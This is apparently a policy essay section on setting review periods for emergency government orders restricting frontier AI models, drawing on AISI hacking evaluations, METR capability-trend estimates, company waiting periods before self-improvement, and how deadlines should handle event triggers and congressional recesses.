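AI develops so fast that the evidence behind an order can become outdated within months, as with AISI's hacking tests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. AISI warned that tests on networks without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the strongest models from one another.

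AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

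The models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even with these advantages, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the change since April as a rapid advance. Under a one-year order, officials could have relied on the April result until the following spring.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it calculated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months, and two models released after February exceeded the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the best models can handle tasks about a third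 longer after 60 days, 55% longer after 90 days and nearly six times as long after a year.

METR found an even faster pace, a doubling about every four months, on a different set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update reported continued exponential growth but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. The estimated growth rate seems more reliable than the estimated task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a consistent error in those times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

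Progress on real work may be slower than extrapolations from METR's data suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates from those extrapolations with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

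Some evidence suggests that the pace is increasing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though Lorica notes the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

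A legislator doesn't need to settle these disputes to choose a period. AISI found a gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models at hacking, so the 180 days in the illustration is a reasonable guess. If progress doubled in speed and the gap halved, the best period would fall from 60 days to 42. The NEA's yearly renewals look far too infrequent in either case.

### Waiting periods at AI companies

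An emergency restriction ends after a set period unless somebody renews it, so the period is a maximum. AI companies have recently been discussing minimum periods. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

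Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Amodei said the wait might get longer, and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) took the gap between the two figures as a sign of commercial pressure. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, which is a fair argument for requiring the longer wait by law.

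The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled what these delays would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports these median results:

| Measure | What it postpones | By how long |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
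| One six-week delay in training a model | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Anthropic's six-week delay gains so little because it happens once and research continues in the meantime, while a waiting period applies again to every new model. Lifland thinks the 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the results for waiting periods rest on the generous assumption that even small improvements would trigger a new wait. The group also favours a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and its results depend on its own view of how far AI will speed up that research. Whatever the exact figures, the number of days in an order is a poor measure of how much time it gains. If the government halted one training run for 45 days so that banks could repair their systems, but let the developer's research continue, the banks might gain less than a week.

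Anthropic's training delay also combines a date with a condition. The company expects to resume in January but will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to The Straits Times. An emergency order could work the same way, as long as someone outside the company judged the progress.

### Dates or events?

A fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody has to notice anything or agree on what it means. But the date may arrive just before important test results, or months after a developer has repaired its model.

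Reviews triggered by events can be better timed. Suitable events include a completed repair, a new attack involving the model, and the release of a free model with the same abilities. The FRONTIER Act provides one such trigger by letting the developer apply for rescission. In the illustration, restrictions continue for an average of 30 days after the danger has passed. That delay would be about half as long if the developer applied immediately and the secretary answered within the bill's 14 days.

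With an event-based trigger, somebody has to decide whether the event has occurred, and officials who want to keep a power may avoid acknowledging that it has. Triggers also go out of date. A rule that called for a review whenever a company released a new model would have missed a jump in the abilities of Mythos Preview, April's leading model. AISI tested a later version and found that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and also completed a second network that the earlier version could not. Naming a particular test in the rule would not work for long either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

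The law should therefore use both a fixed date and triggering events. The date would set the latest time for the next review, and an event could bring the review forward but never postpone it. An early review shouldn't restart the 90-day period unless officials examined all the evidence. Otherwise they could gain another 90 days by briefly reviewing a minor event.

### Equal or changing periods

If the danger is as likely to end in one week as in any other, review periods should be equal in length. If it becomes more likely to end, perhaps because hospitals are about to finish installing a fix, reviews should come closer together. The best period is inversely proportional to the square root of the daily chance that the danger ends, so a fourfold rise in that chance halves the period.

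A short first period makes sense even when nobody can estimate that chance, because officials issue the first order with the least evidence. The FRONTIER Act starts with 45 days and then moves to 90. A law could go further and set reviews on days 30, 90, 180 and 360. That schedule has four reviews in a year, as 90-day periods do, but puts two of them in the first three months. The drawback is the six-month gap at the end, when officials have grown used to the power and most need someone to question it.

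Periods that shorten over time would make an old emergency harder to prolong, as Ackerman's rising majorities would, but without letting a minority block an extension. They would also create more chances for an emergency to lapse by accident. For orders against a single model, the best compromise is probably a short first period followed by equal periods of 60 to 90 days.

### When a deadline falls in a recess

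A recess matters only if Congress has to act. The commerce secretary could renew an order in August as easily as in May. But if renewal required a vote in Congress, a 90-day order that began on 20 May would expire on 18 August, when members are usually away.

The easiest precaution is to let Congress vote early. It could renew an order at any time in the order's last 30 days, and the new period would start on the old expiry date, so an early vote wouldn't shorten the total. If an order was due to expire during a recess, members could vote on renewing it before they left.

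If Congress left without voting, the order could continue until five days after its return, but for no more than 21 days past the original deadline. In the example, the order would end by 8 September at the latest. The cap would stop congressional leaders from prolonging an emergency by staying away. Each order should get only one such extension. If Congress was in session on the deadline and didn't vote, the order should lapse.

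Pending resolutions expire when a Congress ends, so deadlines early in a new Congress need similar treatment. If a deadline falls in the first three weeks of that January, the same 21 days would give committees time to start again.

An attack or an epidemic might still keep members of Congress away for more than three weeks. A federal judge could then extend the order for two weeks at a time, after seeing the evidence that officials would have shown Congress.
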